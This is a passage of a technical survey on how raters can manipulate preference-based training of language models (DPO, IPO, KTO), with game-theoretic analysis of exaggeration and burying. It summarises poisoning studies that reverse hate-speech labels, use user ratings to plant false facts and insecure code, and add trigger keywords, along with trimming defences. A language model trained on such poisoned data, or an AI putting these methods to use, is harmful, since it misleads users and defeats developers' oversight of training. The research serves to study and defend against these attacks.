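$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

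Here $\mu$ is the policy that supplied the responses for comparison. The quantity in the exponent is a response's average chance of beating a draw from $\mu$. This can't exceed 1, so no set of labels can multiply the odds of one response against another by more than $e^{1/\beta}$. A rater who supplies a share $\alpha$ of every pair's labels can change the log of those odds by at most $2\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 2% and $\beta=1$, the rater can change the odds by at most about 4%.

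With two responses, IPO reduces the total influence that answers can have, whereas changing $\beta$ under DPO only redistributes it. Under IPO with $\beta=1$, A's probability rises from 0.38 if it wins no comparisons to 0.62 if it wins all of them.

IPO helps much less with close races when $\beta$ is small. Near an even split, it behaves like ordinary training with a KL coefficient four times as large. At $\beta=0.01$, the rater with 20% of the data in the first example still gains 0.85 by exaggerating. Burying also still works, because the average win rate in the exponent is a Borda score. If raters compare the three responses in the close race equally often, burying B at $\beta=0.01$ gains the rater 0.08 under IPO, compared with 0.24 before.

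The bound also applies when annotators honestly agree. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO trains the policy toward log-odds that exceed the reference policy's by a fixed margin, which is $1/(2\beta)$ in the present notation. The trained policy favours the chosen response only if this margin is larger than the reference policy's log-odds against it. If the reference policy produces A 10% of the time and every label favours A, IPO with $\beta=1$ raises A only to 15%. A becomes the more likely response only if $\beta$ is below 0.23.

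A further objection is that the IPO loss, like DPO's, restrains the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair but not how far each probability moves from the reference, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes. A policy that gives A and B probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 minimizes the loss on that pair, and so does one that gives them 0.062 and 0.038 and puts the other 90% on a response nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique when the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce. Language-model data never come close to covering them all, so the caps on a rater's influence describe the ideal optimum, and a network trained on a few pairs per prompt may converge to a different policy.

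## Language models trained on partly falsified comparisons

The calculations so far describe the exact optimum of a small problem, whereas developers train networks with billions of parameters on a few labels per prompt and usually stop before reaching an optimum. In several studies, researchers have falsified part of the training data and measured how the trained model changed. Their results support some of the predictions from the small problems but cast doubt on the basic assumption that choosing a response makes the policy produce it more often.

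### Reversed labels on one topic

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a training platform whose operator secretly reverses some of a customer's labels. The customer wants a model that avoids hate speech. The operator uses a classifier to find the comparisons that involve hate speech and swaps the chosen and rejected responses in some or all of them. The data were 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. A quarter of these comparisons involved hate speech. The table shows how often two small reward models then agreed with HH-RLHF's own test labels.

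| Topic labels reversed | Share of all labels | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

In the two-response model, reversing a random fraction of a pair's labels leaves the same response ahead until that fraction exceeds one half. GPT-2's accuracy roughly follows this pattern. It barely changes when the operator reverses up to half of the topic's labels, then falls by about three points. DistilBERT's accuracy declines more steadily, perhaps because noise matters more with only about 1,500 labels on the topic.

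Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a narrow change like this one. Suppose a quarter of the test pairs also involved hate speech, and the honest models were as accurate on those as on the rest. A complete reversal on the topic would then lower overall accuracy by only about 8 points. DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which a developer could mistake for an ordinary difference between training runs.

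Entezami and Naseh then used the reward models to train GPT-2 language models of three sizes by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They scored the responses with a reward model fitted to the original labels. Reversing a quarter of the topic's labels was enough to shift the distribution of scores, usually downward. The policy therefore changed even though most of the topic's labels had not been reversed. This is expected under a KL penalty, because the policy depends on the size of the reward gap as well as its sign. The measurement is rough, because the language models had fewer than a billion parameters and the reward model that scored their responses agreed with human labels only about two-thirds of the time.

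Which labels are falsified matters more than how many. Suppose one response wins 90% of its comparisons with another when labels are honest. Reversing a random quarter of all labels lowers its win rate to 70% and shrinks the reward gap from 2.20 to 0.85. Random reversals move every win rate toward one half by the same proportion, so if raters compare all pairs equally often, the learned rewards will rank the responses in the same order given enough data. Reversing every label on a topic that makes up a quarter of the data changes the same number of labels, but the win rate on that topic drops to 10% and the gap becomes −2.20.

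Earlier attacks also aimed at narrow changes. RLHFPoison (2024), which Kusaka and colleagues built on, favoured longer answers. As Entezami and Naseh describe it, *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added fabricated comparisons that favoured texts containing chosen keywords, so that the trained model wrote about those keywords with the sentiment the attacker wanted. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) reversed randomly selected labels under DPO, and in other tests also added a trigger phrase to the prompts. Later work has focused more on manipulation by people with less access, and on defences.

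In some of these attacks, an ordinary rater could supply the labels but not the text, because only someone who can write part of the dataset can add fabricated responses or trigger phrases. Results from such attacks are therefore weak evidence of what a person who only chooses between two responses could do.

### Users who rate a model's answers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users in a position closer to an ordinary person's, who can write prompts and rate the model's answers but can't write the answers themselves. These users have more control than a labeler who is assigned pairs to compare, because they choose the prompts. They tried to make the model accept invented animals as real, repeat false financial news, and write code with a particular security flaw.

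The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Of 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the strategic users and the rest from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Training used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) with β = 0.1. KTO learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. The model chose between a true and a false answer in the forced-choice test and answered freely in the open test.

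| What the users promoted | False option in forced choice, before | After | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% | 51–65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53% | 60% insecure |

The formula for the value of a moved reward helps explain the last column, because a reward shift changes the policy in proportion to how often the policy already produces the response. Going from 5% to 65% in a forced choice multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 35. If the model would have given that answer freely once in 10,000 times, the same multiplier raises that to about once in 280. Insecure code is different because the model presumably writes it fairly often already. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that strengthening an existing habit is easier than overriding what the model knows.

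For the invented animals and false news, open answers didn't change even when the users supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run where they supplied half of 10,000, 16% of open answers contained the false content. Writing false statements directly into the training data had a much larger effect than rating text. When the researchers did this for 10% of 2,000 examples, the model chose the false option in 97% of forced choices and gave it in 93% of open answers.

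Hillel and colleagues conclude that the users' success depends mainly on how many examples they supply and hardly on the amount of other data. With 100 of the users' examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. This agrees with the earlier distinction between a share of a dataset and a share of a pair. The ordinary examples came from a general dataset, so they probably contained few or no ratings that contradicted the false headlines, leaving the users to supply nearly all the data on the relevant prompts. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if honest users rated the same headlines, where the share of a pair should limit a strategic user.

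One active person could give 100 ratings. Routine tests might also miss the change, since the model's score on a general knowledge benchmark stayed about the same.

The evidence for DPO is weaker. With the same data and 10% of the pairs from strategic users, the false option appeared in 11% of forced choices and 5% of open answers, although the paper is unclear about whether 11% is the final rate or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below KTO's 51% to 65%. The result supports the claim that DPO is also open to influence, but doesn't show that it is as open as KTO.

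### The same shift without any false labels

A model may learn to favour a brand even when its raters are honest. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, altered Qwen2.5-7B so that on certain prompts its better responses tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked responses by helpfulness and harmlessness.

In 41% of the resulting pairs, the chosen response contained the keyword and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true in 0.1%. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36% and 1.3%. A comparison doesn't record why the rater chose a response, so the reward model learned to score the keyword highly too. After DPO or reinforcement learning, the share of responses with the keyword rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Hahm and colleagues found milder forms of the effect for promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola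 and Nike when they used a reward model to pick the best of several responses. The amplification disappeared when they removed the link between quality and bias.

A rater who wants to promote a brand can answer honestly when the better response mentions the brand, and skip or misreport the other pairs. If they only skip pairs, none of their answers about quality are false. A shift toward the brand is therefore weak evidence of misreporting unless the developer also knows how the brand was related to quality in the responses that raters saw.

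### Influence is not the same as a gain from lying

Most of these experiments model a saboteur or an outsider with a goal, and few measure how much a rater gains by the rater's own values. Entezami and Naseh give the platform operator the entire dataset and judge the results by the customer's preferences. They don't measure how much the operator values the trained model.

For users who care only about spreading a false claim, the share of open answers containing it is a reasonable measure of payoff. But someone who sincerely believed the claim would give the same ratings, so Hillel and colleagues measure how much influence such ratings have, whatever the motive. Measuring the gain from misreporting would require training one model on a rater's honest answers and another on the same rater's strategic answers, then comparing the two models by that rater's values. Sun, Chen and colleagues made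 such a comparison, but for groups that submitted whole reward models.

Few of the results test the predictions about KL regularization either. Hillel and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in the experiments above, so the results can't show whether the gain rises or falls as β changes.

### When the chosen response loses probability

Raters benefit from exaggerating in the two-response model because each vote for A raises A's probability. In a trained network, however, choosing A can lower its probability.

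*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. Training widened the gap in the intended direction but made both kinds of response much less likely. In a different experiment, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that the chosen response's probability rises slowly before it declines, so stopping early might preserve some of the increase.

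Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, tested six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO on UltraFeedback. They recorded the scores of both responses before and after training steps. The chosen response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. They warn that such failures may encourage annotators to misreport, but they don't work out when misreporting would benefit an annotator.

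Suppose, for example, that a model represents answers only by their length. A has 200 words, B has 300 and C is a single line, with a length of practically zero. The reference policy produces the three equally often and $\beta=1$. Raters compare A with B but neither with C. The model can fit A's wins only with a preference for shorter answers, which favors C most.

| A's win rate over B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
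|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The ratio of A's probability to B's always matches the comparisons, for example 3 to 1 when A wins 75% of the time. But as A wins more often, most of the probability moves from both to C. A reward model that scored answers only by length would lead to the same policies, so the problem isn't limited to DPO.

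Suppose one rater supplies all the comparisons, with a true reward of 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. If the rater answers honestly, A has a 73% win rate and the policy produces it with probability 0.11. If the rater always chooses A, that probability falls to zero. The rater does best by choosing A 44% of the time, which raises the probability to 0.35. The earlier proof that choosing B never helps doesn't apply here because it assumed that the policy could produce only A and B.

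If this rater liked C as much as A, exaggeration would still help them. The covariance rule covers both cases, as long as it includes the shifts of responses nobody compared. Exaggeration helps when the rater also values the responses that gain probability along with A, or instead of it.

### What still holds, and where the probability goes

Bareilles and colleagues prove that one prediction survives for general networks. Suppose training has reached a strict local minimum of the loss, and a rater adds one more choice of A over B with a very small weight $\varepsilon$. Write $p$ for the fitted chance that A beats B, $g$ for the gradient of their score gap with respect to the network's parameters, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gap then changes by approximately

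$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)\;g^{\top}H^{-1}g .$$

This is positive unless $g$ is zero. It has the same form as the result for comparison graphs, where the effect of an added answer was $(1-p)$ times an effective resistance. The theorem covers DPO but not IPO, because under IPO a choice can narrow a gap that is already wide. They also prove that when every response has its own free score, as in the examples of burying and bridges, choosing A raises A's score relative to every other response's. This can fail when responses share features.

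A rater's answer thus still moves A relative to B in the intended direction, at least for small changes near a minimum. Forced-choice tests and reward-model accuracy measure this relative movement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses can become less likely even while their ratio moves in the intended direction, and these measures would miss that.

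For a single training step without regularization, Bareilles and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for A's own score to rise. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the gradients of the two scores. The score rises if

$$g_A\cdot g_A > g_A\cdot g_B .$$

In the length example, the gradients are the responses' lengths in hundreds of words, 2 and 3. The left side is 4 and the right side is 6, so A's score falls. The condition tends to fail when the model represents the two responses similarly and the rejected one has more of the features they share.

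Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derive a closely related criterion from the responses' internal representations. They sum the representations within each response, take the inner product of the chosen and rejected sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen sum. When this similarity score is high, the chosen response tends to lose probability. They call this loss *likelihood displacement* and show that it can occur with just one prompt and one-word answers. The table gives examples of the largest fall in probability during DPO training, averaged over ten runs.

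| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Notable gains, apart from respellings of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |

"No" and "Never" are similar, so training the model away from "Never" also moves it away from "No". In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "Yes", a shift that Razin and colleagues call benign. They found similar results with IPO, so IPO's bound on a rater's influence does not protect against this.

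They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons in which the preferred responses were refusals of unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74% to 33%. A rater who wanted more refusals and chose them in the comparisons would have helped lower the refusal rate.

Displacement also depends on which responses the KL penalty covers. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues show in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty counts only the responses that appear in the data. Training may therefore end at the best policy under this weaker penalty. If some uncompared response has a reward at least as high as that of every compared response, this policy gives each compared response at most 37% of its reference probability. The lost probability may go to responses the model already favours, a pattern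 that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls squeezing.

Ordinary raters can't reliably exploit displacement, because to benefit from reversing an answer they would have to know which features the model uses and which uncompared responses would gain probability. But displacement does make the benefit of exaggerating less certain, especially for a rater who would accept only a few specific responses. A similar problem arises in mathematics, where few answers are correct. According to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies found that DPO tends to worsen performance in mathematics.

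Honest raters face the same risk, because training pushes equally hard on an honest choice of A and an exaggerated one.

### Defences that remove or reweight comparisons

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, build a defence on their earlier finding that flipping a label shifts the DPO gradient by a fixed amount. Because the size of that shift depends only on β and the pair's feature difference, a developer who doesn't know which labels are false can still rank pairs by how much damage a flip could do. Their trimming method discards the $K$ highest-ranked pairs, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft trimming keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

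The main tests used 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped and β set to 1. The policy was a log-linear model using features from a sentence-embedding model, not a full language model. The measure was the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned from the original labels. For scale, a policy that picks two responses equally often has a KL divergence of 0.155 from one that picks them 76% and 24% of the time.

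| Flipped labels | Method | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the largest possible effect | Ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| | Soft trimming | 0.064 |
| | Trimming | 0.018 |
| Chosen to reach a target policy | DPO with a ridge penalty | 0.130 |
| | Soft trimming with the same penalty | 0.123 |
| | Trimming with the same penalty | 0.118 |

The first attack is close to the best case for trimming. If the attacker flips the 48,000 highest-ranked pairs and the developer discards the same 48,000, no false labels remain, and the 0.018 comes entirely from the lost data. Trimming reduced the divergence by only 9% when the attacker chose flips for a particular target.

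Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test. On three datasets, the versions with a ridge penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false, but at lower rates the defence could do more harm than the false labels. One self-interested rater, or even a few dozen, would usually supply far less than 20% of a dataset. The developer also has to guess $K$. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards more honest answers.

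One defence against displacement selects pairs by nearly the opposite rule. Razin and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest similarity scores, which prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen responses. Pipano and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that it gets stronger as the chosen response loses probability. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of Reddit summaries, they report competitive performance and less displacement than under DPO.

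A developer who combined trimming with the similarity filter would discard many of the pairs whose responses differ most and many of those whose responses are most alike. Because neither filter uses the rater's identity, the developer would lose honest raters' answers on those pairs along with strategic raters' answers, and would keep strategic raters' answers on the remaining pairs at full weight.

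## When every rater misreports: equilibria in a shared reward model

So far, one rater has misreported while the others' answers stayed fixed. But if misreporting benefits one rater, it may benefit many, and each rater's answers are then pooled with answers that others have also distorted.

In game theory, a *dominant strategy* does at least as well for a player as any alternative, whatever the other players do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If every player has a dominant strategy, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which the players can reach without guessing what the others will do. Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness as the requirement that honest answering be a dominant strategy for every rater.

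### A head count of raters

With two responses, A and B, always choosing the preferred one is a dominant strategy for a rater who wants the policy to produce it as often as possible. If all raters do this and label equally often, A's pooled win rate is the fraction of raters who prefer A, and it no longer depends on how strongly they prefer it.

In an invented example, 60 raters value response A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 40 value A at 0 and B at 3. The total value to all 100 raters is 12 for A and 120 for B. When raters report honestly, supporters of A choose it 55% of the time, and supporters of B choose A 5% of the time. The table gives the group's total payoff for an even reference policy.

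| Raters' answers | A's win rate | Learned gap, A minus B | Total payoff, $\beta=1$ | Total payoff, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.35 | −0.62 | 82 | 120 |
| All exaggerate | 0.60 | 0.41 | 55 | 12 |

A coin flip between the two responses would give the group 66, so at $\beta=1$ the equilibrium is worse for them than ignoring their answers. Compared with everyone answering honestly, each supporter of A gains 0.05 and each supporter of B loses 0.75. B's supporters can do little about this, since exaggerating too only lowers A's win rate from 0.62 to 0.60.

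Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for linear rewards in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. In their model, each rater supplies a fixed share of the labels on every pair, and the trained model later chooses between the same pairs, in the same proportions, with Bradley–Terry probabilities. A rater then gains by multiplying their true weights by any number above 1, and a larger number always helps more. No finite report is therefore best, and as the number grows, the rater's labels approach always choosing the option they prefer.

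When every rater reaches that limit, the model gives everyone the same expected payoff as a *random dictatorship*, in which a randomly drawn rater decides each case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule is strategyproof. The pooled fit is therefore strategyproof when raters can report only which response they prefer, as under the deterministic benchmark. Their result holds only if the training pairs match the choices the model later faces. It doesn't cover the earlier example of a rater who gained by reversing an answer about a trade-off that prompts rarely offered, or a policy that chooses among three responses.

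Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship, though strategyproof, can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. In the bad cases, which resemble the 60–40 example, a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

They did not find such cases in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in each set. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in how strong they were. This is encouraging, but the study inferred the strength of each person's preferences from how consistently they chose. Someone who always picks their favourite looks as if they care intensely, even if they barely do. Data from raters who had already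 exaggerated would therefore hide the differences in strength that the study was meant to measure.

Honest answers don't capture strength of preference perfectly either. In the first example, the average true gap between A and B is −1.08, but the honest fit gives −0.62. If 80 raters prefer A by 1 and 20 prefer B by 10, honest answers give A a win rate of 58%, although the preferences for B total 200 and those for A only 80. A rater who prefers B by 5 already chooses it almost every time, so a gap of 10 counts for hardly more. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the general point that when users differ, pooled choice rates need not identify average utilities.

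Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and that of the learned policy. In the 60–40 example without a KL penalty, the ratio is 1 with honest answers and 10 in equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case for RLHF and DPO grows at least in proportion to how decisively people choose for a given difference in utility, even without a KL constraint. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs raters compare. These results assume honest raters, but a group that exaggerates gives the same answers as an honest, extremely decisive group, so the developer would be just as uncertain about what people value.

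### When exaggerations cancel

Exaggeration on both sides cancels out only when both sides have the same total room to exaggerate, for example because they are equally large and feel equally strongly. Mild raters have the most room, because they more often pick the option they like less when answering honestly. A rater with a gap of 0.2 does so in 45% of their answers and can switch all of these, while a rater with a gap of 3 has only 5% to switch. In the 60–40 example, the supporters of A therefore raise its win rate by 27 percentage points, and the supporters of B lower it by 2.

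If the sides differ only in size, exaggeration favours the majority. Suppose 60 raters prefer A by 1 and 40 prefer B by 1. Honest answers give A a win rate of 0.55, and exaggerated ones give 0.60. At $\beta=1$, exaggeration raises the group's total payoff slightly, from 50.9 to 52. When all the raters agree, exaggeration helps them all. If they all prefer A by 0.5, the policy produces A 62% of the time with honest answers and every time with exaggerated ones.

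When there are several prompts, misreporting can leave everyone worse off. This can't happen with a single pair of responses, where any change in the policy that hurts one side helps the other. Suppose there are two prompts and two equally large groups with opposite preferences on each. The first group has a gap of 3 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, and the second group has the reverse. With honest answers and $\beta=1$, each group gets its way 70% of the time on the prompt it cares more about and 30% of the time on the other, so each member's total payoff is 2.16. If everyone exaggerates, each group gets its way half the time on both prompts, and the payoff falls to 1.60.

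The raters face a prisoner's dilemma: they would all prefer everyone to be honest, but each does better by exaggerating, no matter what the others do. Honest answers in effect let the groups trade influence, because each gives way on the prompt that matters less to it, and exaggeration prevents this trade.

### Raters who want a balance

So far, each rater's payoff has risen with the probability of their preferred response, so no rater has wanted a mixture. But someone might want a model to write formally in a fifth of its replies and casually in the rest. Preferences like this are *single-peaked*, meaning the rater has an ideal rate and likes an outcome less the further it is from that rate in either direction.

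At $\beta=1$ with an even reference policy, the rate of formal replies equals the pooled win rate of the formal response, which is the weighted average of the rates at which the raters choose it. Economists have studied the same problem under the name *average voting*. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2005) analyses a rule under which each voter names a number and the outcome is a weighted average of the numbers. *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) gives the French training tax as an example. Firms must pay the tax but can choose which schools and training programmes receive it, and small firms typically give the full amount to a single recipient.

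A rater's best strategy depends on the outcome they would get by never choosing the formal response. If that outcome is above their ideal, they should never choose the formal response. If it is below their ideal by more than their share of the data, they should always choose the formal response. In between, they can choose the formal response at a rate that makes the outcome equal their ideal.

Renault and Trannoy prove that there is only one equilibrium outcome. For $n$ raters with equal shares and ideals $b_1,\dots,b_n$, it is

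$$y^*=\operatorname{median}\Big(b_1,\dots,b_n,\ \tfrac1n,\tfrac2n,\dots,\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big).$$

Every rater whose ideal is above $y^*$ always chooses the formal response, and every rater whose ideal is below it never does.

Suppose five raters have ideals of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If each answers at their ideal rate, the outcome is the mean, 0.44. In equilibrium, the two who want 0.9 always choose the formal response and the other three never do, so the outcome is 2/5, or 0.40. The formula also gives 0.40, which is the median of the five ideals and the four extra points, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

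If the third rater's ideal were 0.45 instead of 0.2, that rater would decide the outcome. The other four would still answer at the extremes, and the third would choose the formal response 25% of the time to bring the average to 0.45. The third rater would need at least four comparisons of similar pairs to do this, because a rater who answers only once has to choose an extreme.

The median in the formula links average voting to a classic result from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). Suppose voters with single-peaked preferences report only their ideals, and the voting rule treats all voters alike and never picks an outcome that everyone would agree to change. As Renault and Trannoy state the theorem, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the ideals and $n-1$ fixed points. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues call the fixed points phantom voters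 in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021).

A developer could therefore ask the five raters for their ideals, add the four evenly spaced points and take the median. The outcome would again be 0.40, but nobody would have a reason to lie. For example, a rater who wants 0.9 would not change the median by reporting 1. Without the extra points the median would be 0.2, even though two of the five raters want 0.9. Even spacing also makes the outcome proportional when views are extreme. If two of five raters want only formal replies and three want none, the outcome is 0.4.

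Strategic answers can move the outcome only so far from the honest average. In a large population with equal shares, $y^*$ is the point at which the fraction of raters who want more than $y^*$ is itself $y^*$. Renault and Trannoy show that, if the average ideal is $\bar b$,

$$1-\sqrt{1-\bar b}\;\le\; y^*\;\le\;\sqrt{\bar b}.$$

If the average ideal is 0.5, the outcome lies between 0.29 and 0.71, so the shift is at most 0.21. The median ideal could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. The largest upward shift occurs when about 71% of raters want a rate of 0.71 and the rest want 0. The raters with moderate views again have the most room to exaggerate, since they can go from 0.71 to 1 while the rest are already at their limit.

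The same reasoning applies at other values of $\beta$ if we translate each rater's ideal policy into the win rate that would produce it. At $\beta=0.5$, a rater who wants 90% formal replies needs a win rate of only 75%. The five raters' equilibrium win rate is still 40%, but the policy gives formal replies 31% of the time.

Real people may not misreport so extremely. Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment on average voting by Marchese and Montefiori, who did not find strong misreporting. The outcomes fell between the honest average and the equilibrium.

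### When everyone buries a rival

Exaggeration by one side never makes exaggeration a mistake for the other, but this isn't true of burying. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them B, A, C. All raters value their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and C at 0, and honest raters always choose the response they prefer.

If everyone is honest, A and B each have a win total of 1.5 and C has none. The policy produces A and B half the time each, and every rater's payoff is 0.75. If everyone buries their favourite's rival, C wins half its comparisons with A and half with B. All three totals are then 1, so the rewards are equal. With an even reference policy, a third of the output is now C, which everyone likes least, and every rater's payoff falls to 0.5.

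This tie is not an equilibrium when the policy is soft, which means that it responds gradually to small changes in reward. Suppose a rater who ranks A first goes back to choosing B over C. This raises B's reward by some small amount $\delta$, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves A's where it was. By the covariance rule, the rater's payoff changes by

$$\frac1\beta\cdot\frac13\Big[(0.5-0.5)\,\delta+(0-0.5)(-\delta)\Big]=\frac{\delta}{6\beta}.$$

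The rater values B exactly as much as the current policy, so they lose nothing by making B more likely and gain by making C less likely. For a rater with 2% of the comparisons and $\beta=1$, $\delta$ is 0.027 and the gain is 0.004.

The answer changes when the developer uses no KL penalty and breaks ties at random. If one rater then returned to honesty, B would rank first and the policy would always produce it. A rater who values B at less than 0.5 prefers the three-way lottery, so it is an equilibrium for such raters all to bury, even though they would all be better off if everyone were honest.

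Universal honesty isn't always an equilibrium either. When nobody else buries, C is so unpopular that promoting it seems harmless. As more raters bury, C becomes more likely, and each further reversal does more harm. For many raters with tiny shares and an even reference policy, a rater is indifferent between burying and honesty at the following points, except at $\beta=2$, where honesty is strictly better.

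| $\beta$ | Raters who bury | Probability of C | Each rater's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Mutual burying therefore limits itself in this example. Even at $\beta=0.1$, where nearly everyone does it, the raters lose about a ninth of their honest payoff instead of the third they would lose at the full tie. These figures depend on the symmetry between the two groups and on the middle value of 0.5. Burying may not be as mild in larger sets of responses, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

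### Guessing what the others will do

Raters seldom know one another's preferences, let alone who is answering strategically. With two responses, they don't need this information to decide whether to exaggerate, because exaggerating is a dominant strategy.

A rater who wants a balance has more use for the information. Suppose their ideal is 0.5 and they dislike outcomes in proportion to the squared distance from it. They think the others choose the formal response either 20% or 60% of the time, with equal probability. If this rater supplies half the data, they should choose the formal response 60% of the time, which makes the expected outcome 0.5. If they supply 2%, they should choose it every time, though this raises the expected outcome only to about 0.41.

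Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, prove that this holds generally. Voters who know only the distribution of other people's ideals may vote between the extremes if their own ideal falls within a middle range. As the largest individual share approaches zero, that range shrinks to a point, almost everyone votes at an extreme, and the outcome converges to the one fully informed voters would reach. Uncertainty about others therefore leads only raters with a large share to report more moderately.

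The missing information matters more for burying, because a rater has to predict the other raters' honesty as well as their tastes, and so could know exactly how popular each response is and still not know whether to bury. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, burying helps a rater who expects fewer than 64% of the others to bury and hurts one who expects more. A rater with a small share also has very little to gain or lose. Widespread exaggeration therefore seems much more likely than widespread burying, because exaggerating requires no forecast and some raters may answer decisively without any strategy.

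### A model in which honesty is dominant

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Bradley–Terry model but reaches the opposite conclusion. It studies a model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own outputs. In each round, an Owner, representing the developer, filters the outputs, and a Public then chooses which of the released outputs to share and keep. Each selects from a pool of samples and is more likely to pick those that its own reward function scores higher. Theorem 6 states that honest reporting is weakly dominant for both, meaning that neither can gain by reporting a false reward function, whatever the other reports.

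The reason is which outputs survive to the end of the process. According to the paper's earlier theorems, if the Owner and the Public share any favourite outputs, only those survive. If not, the survivors are those the Public likes best among the Owner's favourites. In both cases, the Owner first narrows the outputs to its favourites, and the Public then chooses among them.

Neither the Owner nor the Public can then gain by lying. An honest Owner gets its highest possible reward. The Public can't change which outputs the Owner leaves it to choose from, so it does best by naming its true favourite among them. Exaggerating doesn't help, because doubling a reward function doesn't change which outputs score highest. Only the order of preference at the top matters, and each side's payoff counts only what the model produces after infinitely many rounds.

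Raters who share a reward model act at the same time, none has priority over the others, and their payoff comes from a policy after a finite amount of training. Preference strength also affects the result because it determines how often an honest rater chooses each response.

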